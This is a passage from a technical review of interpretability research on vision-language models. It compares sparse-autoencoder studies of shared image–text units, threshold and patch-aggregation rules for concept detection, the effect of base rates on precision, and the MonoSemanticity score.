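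Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, argue that shared units do most of this work and that ordinary training hides them. They start from what they call the Iso-Energy assumption. If unit $k$ stands for a shared concept, its average squared activation, or energy, should be the same in both modalities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{img}[f_k^2] = \mathbb{E}_{txt}[f_k^2]$$

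A unit can have equal energy in images and text but mean different things in each. For example, it could represent pugs in photographs and umpires in captions. A unit with the same meaning in both can also have unequal energy, because captions leave things out. If grass is visible in 30 of 100 photographs but only one caption mentions it, images supply 97 per cent of the energy of a perfect grass unit. Dhimoïla and colleagues count a unit as shared when images supply between 5 and 95 per cent of its energy, so they would class this one as image-only. They found that the exact cutoff made little difference, because most units were close to 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

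Their aligned SAE has one extra term in its loss:

$$L = L_{SAE} - \beta \, \overline{\cos(f^{img}, f^{txt})}$$

The cosine compares the activations for an image with those for its own caption, which makes it a stricter test than equal energy. In the dog example, separate units give a cosine of 0. The shared version gives 0.5, because the photograph and the caption each activate two units and have one in common. The weight $\beta$ has to be small. Below 0.0001 the term had almost no effect, and above 0.001 training produced units that were active on every input, which raise the cosine without representing anything.

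The underlying SAE uses matching pursuit. It picks the unit that best fits the embedding, subtracts that unit's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder, 20 times in these experiments.

The first test of both versions used artificial data with known units. When the concepts were shared, the average similarity between learned and true activations was 0.29 for the standard SAE and 0.52 for the aligned one, which still missed much of the true structure. When the concepts weren't shared, the figures were 0.83 and 0.81, so the extra term did not create false shared units.

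They then trained on a million image-caption pairs from LAION, using six models, including OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. To see which units connect the modalities, they divided the total bridge score for pairs with at least one shared unit by the total for pairs with none. They also deleted all single-modality units and measured recall, the share of images and captions whose true partner ranked first in a batch of 256.

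| Model | Bridge ratio, standard SAE | Bridge ratio, aligned SAE | Recall, all aligned units | Recall, shared units only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.33 | 4.23 | 0.882 | 0.760 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.57 | 4.09 | 0.909 | 0.891 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 4.07 | 16.02 | 0.952 | 0.933 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.74 | 16.58 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 0.907 | 0.901 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 0.307 | 0.313 |

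The paper's conclusion that shared units carry the whole connection between images and text is too strong. At a ratio of 1.48, pairs of single-modality units still supply about 40 per cent of SigLIP2's bridge score. Deleting these units lowered recall by 12 points in the smallest CLIP model, but by at most 2 points on LAION in the other five models.

### What deleting single-modality units does

The modality gap is usually measured as the distance between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding. Deleting the single-modality units cut this distance from 0.72 to 0.04 in the smallest CLIP model. A stricter measure, which compares the whole distributions, fell from 0.68 to 0.36, so image and text embeddings still differed.

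The deletion lowered recall on COCO in all six models, by 3 to 10 points. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, rising by 0.7 points on average. All these comparisons start from rebuilt embeddings, and the rebuilding lowered performance far more than the deletion did. According to the appendix of *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, the smallest CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy was 60 per cent with its original embeddings and 35 per cent with rebuilt ones.

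Subtracting each modality's mean is a much simpler way to close the gap between the image and text means. On LAION, it raised recall by an average of 1 point, whereas deleting units lowered it by 2.6 points. But in the smallest CLIP model, it left the two distributions almost as far apart as before. It also transferred badly to COCO, where subtracting means computed on LAION left a distance of 0.35 between the means, compared with 0.15 after deleting units.

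The deleted units were of two kinds. A few very active ones had nearly identical vectors and were never active at the same time, so as a group they acted as an almost constant offset for their modality. The others represented specific content, such as bad cropping in photographs or strings of famous names in captions. Bad cropping occurs only in images, so a unit that responds to only one modality is not always faulty.

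Shared units were also useful for editing image embeddings with text. To search for a sapphire, a user can add the text embedding of "is not red but blue" to the embedding of a ruby photograph. A classifier could tell such sums from real image embeddings with 86 to 99 per cent accuracy. Adding only the text's shared units reduced this to between 61 and 77 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. In searches for clothes, this improved average recall by only 0.002 to 0.018.

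### Reading both sides of a unit

Energy and recall don't show what a unit responds to. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) uses language models to describe each unit's images and texts separately and then compare the descriptions. The paper uses patch tokens and text tokens from four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a conversational model from Alibaba.

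The structured SAE is a TopK SAE with two extra penalties, which apply only to image patches. An algorithm first groups the patches into regions, using the model's attention and the distance between patches. The first penalty applies to units that are active in several regions. It squares each unit's total activity over regions, so one unit active at strength 1 in two regions adds a penalty of 4, while two units that are each active at strength 1 in only one region add a total of 2. The second penalizes having many units active in the same region.

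To compare the modalities, Qwen3-VL-8B described the image patches that activated a unit. Qwen3-30B then summarised the image side and the text side, and judged whether the two summaries agreed. The consistency rate is the share of multimodal units that passed:

| Layer | Multimodal units, standard → structured | Consistent among these | Consistent among all described units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% → 72.1% | 29.4% → 33.7% | 22.7% → 24.3% |
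| 10 | 77.0% → 48.2% | 32.7% → 36.6% | 25.2% → 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% → 40.4% | 32.2% → 34.8% | 21.9% → 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6% → 54.9% | 30.8% → 31.9% | 20.2% → 17.5% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Liao and colleagues emphasise the rise in consistency, but the structured SAE also has far fewer multimodal units, so in three of the four layers a smaller share of all its units is consistent. The text side of multimodal units also became slightly purer, although no penalty was applied to it. Cleaner image units may have caused this, or the less coherent units may have dropped out of the multimodal group.

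Even with the structured SAE, about two thirds of the units that responded to both modalities had image and text descriptions that didn't match. One unit responded to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text. Another responded to city skylines in images and to Pomeranians in text. Some mismatches may be mistakes by the language models, so these rates need a human check. It would also help to know how often the judge accepts a match when the image summary and text summary come from different units.

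### One encoder, two decoders

In the dog example, separate units helped because each decoder vector had to include $i$ or $t$. *VL-SAE* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removes that advantage by giving the SAE one encoder and two decoders. A single dog unit can then add $i + g$ when the SAE reconstructs an image embedding and $t + g$ when it reconstructs a caption embedding.

The encoder also works differently. For an embedding $z$ and a unit's weight vector $w$, the activation is

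$$2 - \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(z, w)}$$

If an image vector and a caption vector are scaled to length 1 and have cosine $c$, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$. By the triangle inequality, an image and a caption at distance $d$ from each other can differ by at most $d$ in any unit's activation. This guarantee is weak when the modality gap is large. If a photograph and its caption have a cosine of 0.3, their distance is 1.18, so the bound allows a unit's activation to differ by up to 1.18 on a scale from 0 to 2. TopK then keeps only the largest activations, so even a small difference can decide whether a unit stays active.

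Shen and colleagues collected the images and texts that most activate each unit and used CLIP to measure their similarity. In a good dictionary, similarity should be high within a unit and low between units.

| Model and SAE | Within a unit | Between units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, standard | 0.189 | 0.169 | 0.020 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, VL-SAE | 0.213 | 0.115 | 0.099 |
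| LLaVA-1.5, standard | 0.209 | 0.190 | 0.018 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VL-SAE | 0.226 | 0.183 | 0.043 |

With the standard SAE, a unit's images were hardly closer to its own texts than to those of other units. With VL-SAE, this difference was about five times as large for OpenCLIP and more than twice as large for LLaVA. However, the test uses CLIP to measure closeness, so a unit whose images and texts show different concepts would still look consistent if CLIP confuses those concepts.

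Matching images and texts don't have high cosine similarity in LLaVA's hidden layers, so the team first trained a separate autoencoder to bring them closer together. Without it, the difference fell to 0.005, so some of the sharing may come from this extra training and not from LLaVA itself.

A dictionary that works for both modalities can help show where generated text differs from an image. For a photograph of a kitchen, LLaVA wrongly mentioned a microwave and a refrigerator. The image activated units for ovens and stoves, while the generated text activated units for microwaves and refrigerators. Adding the similarity of unit activations to OpenCLIP's ordinary cosine similarity, with a weight chosen for each task, also raised average zero-shot accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 points.

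### Training on images and testing on captions

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested SAEs on captions after training them only on image embeddings. The two Matryoshka SAEs still reconstructed the caption embeddings well, and far better than TopK did.

That is weak evidence for shared units, because these SAEs keep more units active than the embedding has dimensions. With that many vectors, an SAE can reconstruct almost any embedding, including that of a caption about a dog, without using the "dog" unit. A better test would check whether a photograph and its caption activate the same units more often than a photograph and a random caption do.

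### What counts as evidence for a shared unit

Activity in both images and text is the weakest evidence that a unit means the same thing in each, as the pug and umpire unit shows. Better evidence is that the unit responds to both the image and the text in matching pairs, and responds more weakly to mismatched pairs. But a unit that responds to kitchens in images and refrigerators in text could also pass this test. Matching descriptions of what the unit responds to in images and in text are more informative, if the model under study isn't the one judging whether they match.

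The most direct test treats the unit as two detectors, one for images and one for text. People label a set of photographs and a set of captions for the same concept, and the unit has to reach a good F1 on each. The sets should include likely confusions, such as kitchens without a refrigerator when the concept is "refrigerator". Each modality may need its own threshold, since a shared unit can still respond more strongly to one of them. Someone who only wants to detect dogs in photographs needs only the labeled photographs.

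The studies disagree most about how common shared units are. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that single-modality units dominate and connect through bridges, while Dhimoïla and colleagues found mostly shared units, along with a few very active single-modality ones. The studies used different SAEs, which explains part of the disagreement. In the appendix's comparison on the smallest CLIP model, the bridge ratio was 0.33 for plain matching pursuit, 0.97 for BatchTopK and 4.23 for the aligned SAE. With a dictionary eight times larger and 50 active units, BatchTopK reached 2.71 without an alignment term, about the same as the aligned SAE's 2.69. In the smaller dictionary, deleting single-modality units lowered recall by only 5 points for BatchTopK, compared with 12 for the aligned SAE.

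The share of multimodal units also depends on the model. Liao and colleagues found that 66 to 77 per cent of a standard SAE's units were multimodal in Qwen2.5-VL, the opposite of what Papadimitriou and colleagues saw in CLIP. However, Liao and colleagues classified units by their descriptions rather than by average activation. A count of shared units therefore depends on the SAE, the dataset and the definition of a shared unit as much as on the vision-language model.

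## Where should the threshold be set, and over which parts of the image?

Even a correctly named unit gives only a score, so a detector also needs a threshold and, if the model scores every patch, a way to combine the patch scores. These choices depend on each other because a threshold that rarely causes an error on a single patch can cause one on almost every image if the detector uses the highest of 256 patch scores.

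### Four threshold rules

The simplest rule counts a concept as present whenever its unit is not zero. This only makes sense if the unit is usually zero. In the Matryoshka SAE from Zaigrajew and colleagues that favours small $k$, about 1,050 of the 6,144 units are active for an average image, so the rule would count more nameable things than any photograph shows.

The average unit in this SAE is active on 17.1 per cent of images. If its concept is present in 1 per cent of images, precision can't exceed 0.01/0.171, or about 6 per cent, even if the unit is active on every image that contains the concept. The rule is safer for sparser SAEs but still unreliable, because TopK can keep units active for concepts that aren't in the image, and JumpReLU's internal thresholds are set for reconstruction rather than detection.

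A second rule fixes how often a unit exceeds its threshold. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) set the threshold for each unit of an image classifier so that the unit's activation exceeded it at 0.5 per cent of all locations in all images. The paper then compared the locations above the threshold with human-labelled regions, using intersection over union (IoU), the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover. It counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU was above 0.04.

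That threshold is low. If the unit's region and the labelled region each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the cutoff has no stated justification and that even the best examples shown reach only 0.30. Bau and colleagues had already written that a different cutoff changes the number of detectors but not their qualitative results.

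The fixed quantile causes some of the low IoU values. If a concept covers 5 per cent of all locations and the quantile limits a unit to responding at 0.5 per cent of them, the unit's IoU can't exceed 0.10, even if every response is correct. If the concept covers more than 12.5 per cent, as sky or wall might in some collections, the IoU can't reach 0.04. A fixed quantile needs no labels, which also makes it useful for choosing the images used to name a unit, but using the same one for every concept amounts to assuming that all concepts are equally common.

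With labelled images, a researcher can try many thresholds and keep the one with the best F1. Take again the readout that found 15 of 20 dogs in 100 images and raised 3 false alarms. Other thresholds might have given these results:

| Threshold | Dogs found, of 20 | False alarms, of 80 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 20 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 16 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
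| 0.6 | 17 | 5 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.6. Because these images were used to choose the threshold, an unbiased F1 has to be measured on different images. Researchers therefore choose the threshold on a validation set and report F1 on a separate test set.

The threshold that maximises F1 can accept more doubtful images than a user wants. F1 equals $2t/(m+P)$, where $t$ is the number of correct detections, $m$ the number of all detections and $P$ the number of images with the concept. Accepting one more image, which has a probability $p$ of showing the concept, changes the expected F1 to $2(t+p)/(m+1+P)$. This is an increase only if $p$ is above half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.81, accepting an image with only a 41 per cent chance of showing a dog therefore still raises the expected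 F1. A weaker readout has a lower F1, so it should accept more doubtful images to maximise it. If the scores carry no information, the best policy is to answer "present" every time, which gives an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$ for a base rate $\pi$. That is 0.33 when 20 per cent of images show the concept and 0.67 when half do.

The remaining rule limits false positives. The user chooses what share of images without the concept may trigger the readout, then sets the threshold just high enough to stay within that limit. With a limit of 5 per cent, or 4 of the 80 images, the table gives a threshold of 0.7. This rule needs only images known to lack the concept, and its threshold doesn't depend on how common the concept is. It doesn't guarantee any level of recall, though, so someone still has to check how many dog images trigger the readout at that threshold.

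### The highest of 256 scores

Suppose a patch without the concept has a 2 per cent chance of scoring above the threshold, and a CLIP image has 256 patches. If the patches were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an image without the concept would be

$$1 - 0.98^{256} = 0.994$$

If each of an image's 256 patches independently has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, a readout that takes the maximum over patches would report the concept in 99.4 per cent of the images that lack it. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent of images, the rate per patch would have to be about a hundred times lower, at $1 - 0.95^{1/256}$, or about 0.02 per cent.

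Real patches are not independent, because neighbours show similar things and exchange information. If patches always crossed the threshold in blocks of 16, an image would have only 16 independent chances of a false alarm, and the 2 per cent rate would produce false alarms in 28 per cent of images. The right number of blocks is not known in advance, so it is more practical to compute the maximum score for each validation image and set the threshold from those maxima, which already reflect any correlation between patches.

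The mean has the opposite weakness, because it can miss small objects. Suppose background scores are again independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A small object covers 4 of the 256 patches and raises their scores by 4. The image's mean rises by 4 × 4/256 = 0.0625, which is one standard deviation of the mean, so many images without the object will score higher. The maximum typically rises from about 2.8 to about 5, which is easy to detect.

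Now suppose that a texture covers half the image but raises each score there by only 0.5. The mean rises by 0.25, which is four times its standard deviation. The maximum typically rises from 2.8 to 3.1, which is less than its normal variation between images. In this simple model, the mean is better for detecting weak, widespread signals, while the maximum is better for small, strong ones. Finding out which kind is more common in real embeddings requires measuring them.

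### Scores inside and outside the concept

Goldberg and colleagues studied this in the most detail. They computed patch scores in CLIP ViT-L/14 and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct on COCO, Pascal and OpenSurfaces, three image collections in which people have outlined objects, parts or materials. For each concept, they compared the scores of patches inside the outlines with those of patches from images that lack the concept. They left out background patches from images that contain the concept, because attention can carry information about a dog, for example, into the grass beside it. They also ran the experiments on text.

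After the team subtracted the mean from all embeddings, the scores of patches outside the concept formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution around zero. In early layers, the scores of patches inside the concept had a similar distribution. In later layers they spread upwards, but unevenly. Even in the best layer, only about 40 per cent of patches inside the concept scored above the 98th percentile of the patches outside it.

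In OpenSurfaces, however, most images with a concept had at least one patch above that level. By the calculation above, most images *without* the concept could have one too, so such a patch isn't enough to detect the concept. The useful patches score much higher. Goldberg and colleagues call patches above a high, concept-specific threshold SuperActivators, and they count a concept as present if the image has at least one. This is the same as checking whether the image's highest patch score is above the threshold.

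### Why a few tokens stand out

The study offers a mathematical account of how such a tail could arise. A transformer layer contains attention heads, each of which adds to every token a weighted average of information from all the tokens. Goldberg and colleagues consider a head aligned with one concept. The concept scores determine how much attention one token pays to another, and what the head copies across is again the concept score. If token $i$ has score $s_i$, one pass through such a head gives

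$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the concept directs attention and $\lambda$ how strongly the head writes it back. Both are positive. Three results follow:

1. Every gap between two tokens grows. A gap $\Delta$ becomes $(1 + \lambda\gamma V)\Delta$, where $V$ is the variance of the scores, weighted by attention and averaged over the gap.
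2. Gaps near the top grow faster than the rest while the attention-weighted scores have a long upper tail, with many low values and a few high ones. The study calls this tail amplification.
3. As the gaps widen, attention settles on the most extreme tokens. High-scoring tokens then all receive nearly the same addition, and the ratios between them approach 1.

In a small example with $\gamma = \lambda = 0.5$, eight of ten tokens score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2. A token that scores 0 attends equally to all ten and gains half their average score, rising to 0.15. The other two attend more to the high scorers and rise to 1.29 and 2.48. The gap between the bottom and middle scores grows by 14 per cent, and the gap between the middle and top scores by 20 per cent. The ratio of the middle score to the top one also rises slightly, from 0.50 to 0.52, which is the start of the levelling described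 in the third result. According to Goldberg and colleagues, real models have too few layers for the levelling to catch up with the widening gaps.

These results assume a perfectly aligned head and no interference. A second proof allows bounded noise from other heads and layers, but it guarantees growth only for gaps that are already large compared with the overall spread. Moderate noise in the attention weights can remove the guarantee for every pair.

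The team compared each head's alignment with a concept to its alignment with 5,000 random directions, and found at least one aligned head for every concept in every model, with a median of six. They then removed heads one at a time and measured the gap between the top 5 per cent of scores and the middle ones. Removing the most aligned heads first shrank this gap more than removing heads in random order for 80 of the 83 concept-model pairs. The exceptions were "appliance", "electronic" and "TV" in CLIP.

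This is good evidence that aligned heads help to create the tail, but it doesn't show that the highest scores fall in images that contain the concept. The equation uses only scores, so if a patch of lawn starts with a high score for "dog", the head amplifies that score too. The theory also assumes the initial skew without explaining it. The only way to check the tail is to count how many of the highest scores fall in images that show the concept.

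### What the maximum gains

For the main comparison, Goldberg and colleagues trained linear separators on Llama's tokens. They chose the layer and the threshold separately for each concept and each aggregation, using validation F1, so no method had to work with settings tuned for another. The average F1 on test images, with common concepts counting for more, was:

| Method | COCO | OpenSurfaces | Pascal |
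|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Last token | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| CLS token | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Mean of tokens | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Maximum of tokens | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

The maximum is clearly best on COCO and Pascal. Its lead is smaller on OpenSurfaces, whose concepts are materials such as wood, fabric and paint. This may be because materials often cover large areas, which would favour the mean, or because they are harder to recognise. The first two rows show that an F1 of 0.4 can mean little, since one arbitrary patch achieves it.

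With CLIP on COCO, the maximum scored 0.79 and the next-best method, the CLS token, scored 0.70. On simple computer-generated pictures of a single coloured object, the maximum and the CLS token both scored 0.99, while the mean scored 0.81. Across six image and text collections, with two models for each and four ways of making concept vectors, the maximum had the best average in 47 of 48 cases.

The comparison with asking the model is less fair. The separators had labelled training patches, a choice of layers and a tuned threshold. The model got one fixed question, "Is the concept of c present in the following?", with the concept's name in place of c, and only the answer "Yes" counted as a detection. That question is misleading for some labels. "Indoor" in COCO is a group of objects such as books and clocks, so "Yes" is a reasonable answer for an empty room but counts as an error. Better wording,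 or a tuned threshold on the probability of "Yes", might narrow the gap.

### How far up the tail

The maximum could perform best even if most patches inside a concept were informative, so Goldberg and colleagues tested how much of the distribution is useful. They set the threshold so that a chosen share $\delta$ of the patches *inside* the concept exceeded it, then varied $\delta$. For most concepts, F1 was highest when $\delta$ was between 5 and 10 per cent. Lowering the threshold further detected more true patches but also admitted too much noise from other images.

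A threshold that rejects over 90 per cent of true patches can still detect most objects, because only one patch per object needs to exceed it. If an object covers 20 patches and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, at least one does so 88 per cent of the time. If the chance per patch is 5 per cent, the probability of detection is 64 per cent for that object and 95 per cent for one that covers 60 patches. Small objects therefore need a lower threshold, which may be one reason the best $\delta$ differs between concepts.

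The best threshold also varies with layer depth. When the team looked at each layer separately, the best value for images was often between 10 and 30 per cent in later layers. Almost no concept did best at 50 per cent or more, so the general finding holds, but the best value is not always 5 to 10 per cent.

As a shortcut, the team tried $\delta$ = 10 per cent for every concept. For Llama, this gave an F1 of 0.80 on COCO, 0.55 on OpenSurfaces and 0.78 on Pascal. These scores are 0.02 to 0.05 lower than with tuning, but still better than those of every other method in the table. The shortcut doesn't save any labelling, because finding the top 10 per cent of patches inside a concept requires outlines of the concept, whereas tuning the threshold for F1 requires only a yes-or-no label for each validation image.

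SAE units were the exception. The team took a ready-made SAE for a late layer of CLIP and picked, for each concept, the unit with the best validation F1. On COCO, the maximum and the mean both scored 0.58, and the CLS token scored 0.42. The maximum and the mean were also close on the other two image collections, and F1 hardly changed with $\delta$. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty suppresses weak activations and shrinks strong ones, which leaves less contrast between the top and the middle of the distribution. Another possible reason is that an SAE sets many background patches to zero, so they no longer obscure a small object in the mean.

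The project's website, DebugML, advises readers to "Ignore the bulk, only trust the tail." This advice therefore fits concept vectors from labels or clusters better than SAE units. For an SAE, a researcher has little reason to prefer the maximum before trying both. Results from one SAE at one layer are also weak evidence for a general rule about SAEs.

### Finding the region

A threshold that works well for detecting a concept works poorly for mapping where it appears in an image. In most images with a concept, there was at most about one SuperActivator for every five patches of the concept. Even if all of them lay inside the concept's outline, a map made only of SuperActivators would have a precision of 1 but a recall of at most 0.2, and so an F1 of at most 0.33.

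Goldberg and colleagues average the embeddings of an image's own SuperActivators and look for the parts of the image that make its tokens similar to that average. The usual approach uses the general concept vector instead of the average. They find these parts with nine attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributes to a result. One of these, LIME, perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the effects. The table compares LIME's maps with the simplest map, the raw patch scores $z \cdot v_c$, by F1 against the outlines, using linear separators.

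| Images and model | Raw patch scores | LIME, concept vector | LIME, SuperActivators |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, CLIP | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| COCO, Llama | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Pascal, CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Pascal, Llama | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| OpenSurfaces, CLIP | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| OpenSurfaces, Llama | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

SuperActivators always improved LIME's maps, though sometimes only slightly. Across the six main image and text collections, they matched or improved the attribution maps in 96 per cent of comparisons. But on COCO, none of the nine methods came close to the raw scores, with or without SuperActivators; the best reached 0.55 for Llama and 0.43 for CLIP. SuperActivators therefore improve localisation by attribution methods, but the raw scores are better for outlining objects in COCO.

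The comparison also covers only images that contain the concept and have at least one SuperActivator. So it measures how well a map outlines something the readout has already found, and doesn't account for the objects the readout missed.

The maps from SuperActivators also did better on two tests that add or remove the highest-ranked parts of the input and track its similarity to the target. With LIME on COCO, the insertion score rose from 0.397 to 0.438, and the deletion score, where lower is better, fell from 0.007 to 0.005. These gains are harder to interpret than agreement with an outline because the two kinds of map have different targets.

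### Reading the embedding or asking the model

Goldberg and colleagues asked only one model about images, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which dates from 2024. More recent comparisons don't repeat their experiment, but they show that what performs best depends on the concept.

de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, tested 570 attributes of objects. The model's own answers were right 83.0 per cent of the time, and linear probes trained on 16 examples 69.6 per cent. When the task was to choose one of four colours, the model scored 90.0 per cent and the probes 55.0. For names of objects the order was reversed, with 82.3 per cent for the model and 86.8 for the probes. Sixteen examples are few, and probes with more data would probably do better.

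Their own method falls between the two. It asks the model a question, such as which word best describes an object's colour, calculates how small changes in the image tokens would change the answer, and uses the result as a linear readout. With 16 examples, it was right 73.7 per cent of the time on the 570 attributes. The offset mattered here too. The calculated offset could make the readout favour "blue" over "red" by a factor of 33 because of the images used to build it, so the team set the offset to zero.

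All these readouts average the tokens inside a mask of the object. The mask already locates the object, so there is no need to take the maximum to find it. The results measure how well an attribute can be read from the right patches, but they don't test ways of searching a whole image for it.

Asking a model about a diagram can be less accurate than probing its hidden states. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL 8B on simple drawings of nodes joined by arrows. The model was right about an arrow's direction in 53.9 per cent of cases and about whether a path of several arrows existed in 55.9 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Linear probes could recover both from its hidden states, although only weakly for paths.

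The colour of a node was readable mainly from patches near that node, while the number of nodes or arrows was readable from almost every patch, including empty background. Facts about a particular arrow were hard to read from any single patch in the image encoder, but much easier to read from the question's text tokens, at the words that named the nodes. A readout that uses only the image patches would miss the information in the text tokens.

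Yoshida and colleagues also found that, on some patches, their first probes reached nearly perfect accuracy by detecting whatever colour was there, whether or not it belonged to the right node. Adding diagrams in which the node was missing, with "absent" as the correct answer, fixed this. A detector for a small object needs the same kind of negative example.

Their summary score for a layer is the accuracy at the best of its 256 patches, so chance alone can raise it. For a question with two answers, each test set has 200 diagrams. A probe that guessed at random would be right 50 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and the best of 256 independent guessers would typically reach about 60 per cent. Patches are correlated, so the best accuracy expected from guessing is lower than that, but a best-patch accuracy slightly above 50 per cent is still no evidence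 of a signal.

Some recent work avoids the search by averaging. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* takes the mean over all tokens in each layer of Qwen2.5-VL before training its probes. This is defensible for a relation between a worker and an excavator, which no single patch may show, but it could easily hide what the model has encoded about a helmet in the distance.

### When the concept is rare

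A threshold fixes recall and the false-alarm rate, at least as long as the images are of the same kind. It doesn't fix precision. If $r$ is recall, $a$ the share of concept-free images that trigger the readout, and $\pi$ the base rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + a(1-\pi)}$$

For a readout with a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent per image, 10,000 images would give:

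| Base rate | Images with the concept | Found | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 160 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 500 | 400 | 190 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 198 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 200 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

When the base rate falls from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, the share of detections that are correct falls from ten in eleven to less than one in three. Raising precision back to 0.9 at the same recall would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.09 per cent of images.

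Published F1 scores often come from the upper rows of such a table. Goldberg and colleagues dropped concepts with fewer than 100 to 300 examples, depending on the collection, because they needed enough images to build each vector. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means an F1 of 0.83 on COCO is an average over fairly common things such as people, cars and chairs, and can't be applied to a search for something that appears once in a thousand photographs.

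The best threshold also changes with the base rate. If the 20 dogs from the first table were among 1,000 images instead of 100, and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the threshold of 0.6 would produce about 61 false alarms and its F1 would fall from 0.81 to 0.35. The threshold of 0.9, which had looked too strict, would now be the best, with an F1 of 0.62. A threshold tuned on a validation set with many positives is therefore too low for a collection with few. When only the base rate differs, the user can measure recall and the false-alarm rate at each threshold, put them into the formula with the base rate expected in use, and pick the threshold again.

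The F1 of 0.62 assumes no false alarms, based on 80 images that produced none. By a standard rule of thumb, zero events in $n$ trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about $3/n$. Here that is 3.75 per cent, or 37 false alarms among the 980 images without a dog, which would lower F1 to 0.27. For rare concepts, most of the labelling should therefore go into images without the concept. Checking a false-alarm rate of 0.09 per cent takes thousands of them, since even 10,000 would produce only about nine false alarms.

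## Do the units match what people annotate, and react when only that changes?

A readout can have a sensible name and a well-chosen threshold even if its unit tracks something other than the named concept. The easiest check, which needs no labels, is whether the images that activate a unit resemble one another, but this can't show that the unit matches any concept people would name. Researchers need annotated images to show that. They also need pairs of images in which the concept changes and the surroundings don't, to rule out that the unit tracks only the concept's usual surroundings.

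### Do a unit's images look alike?

Pach, Karthik and colleagues introduced the MonoSemanticity score (MS) in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. A separate image encoder, usually Meta's DINOv2, which learned from images alone, gives the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair of images. The unit's activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and written $\tilde a_n$, determine how much each pair counts:

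$$MS = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m \, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

Suppose a unit has rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8 on two photographs of dogs and 0.1 on a photograph of a car. The dogs have a similarity of 0.7 to each other and 0.1 to the car. The pair of dogs has a weight of 0.8, and the pairs with the car have weights of 0.1 and 0.08. The score is 0.578/0.98 = 0.59, and the car has little effect on it because its pairs have small weights.

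The preprint of the same paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights, which doesn't fit the scores near 1 that the preprint reports. If a unit responded at full strength to 500 of 50,000 images and to no others, and those 500 were identical, the preprint's formula would give 0.0001, while the published formula would give 1.

This difference could mislead anyone comparing studies. Chiaburu and colleagues report mean scores between 0.0004 and 0.106 for SAEs trained on patch tokens, and their sparser SAEs scored lower in all nine combinations of encoder and dataset. Pach and colleagues found the opposite, with the mean rising from 0.07 with 50 active units per image to 0.37 with one. Dividing by the number of pairs would give sparse units low scores, because most of their pairs have a weight of zero. But the scores may also be low because patch tokens are harder to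 separate into concepts.

To compare MS with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 images that most strongly activated one unit beside the 16 for another, and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people answered each of 1,000 questions. The majority picked the unit with the higher MS in 82.8 per cent of cases, weighting all sizes of score gap equally. Agreement was 56.6 per cent for gaps below 0.1, little better than chance, and 100 per cent for gaps above 0.8. The preprint's main text gives lower figures (79.0 per cent overall, rising from 55.7 to 93.5), but its appendix matches the published ones.

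Large gaps between units' MS scores are rare. In one of the team's SAEs with 3,072 units, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.19, so two units picked at random would typically differ by about 0.2. When the gap was about that size, people agreed with MS only about two thirds of the time.

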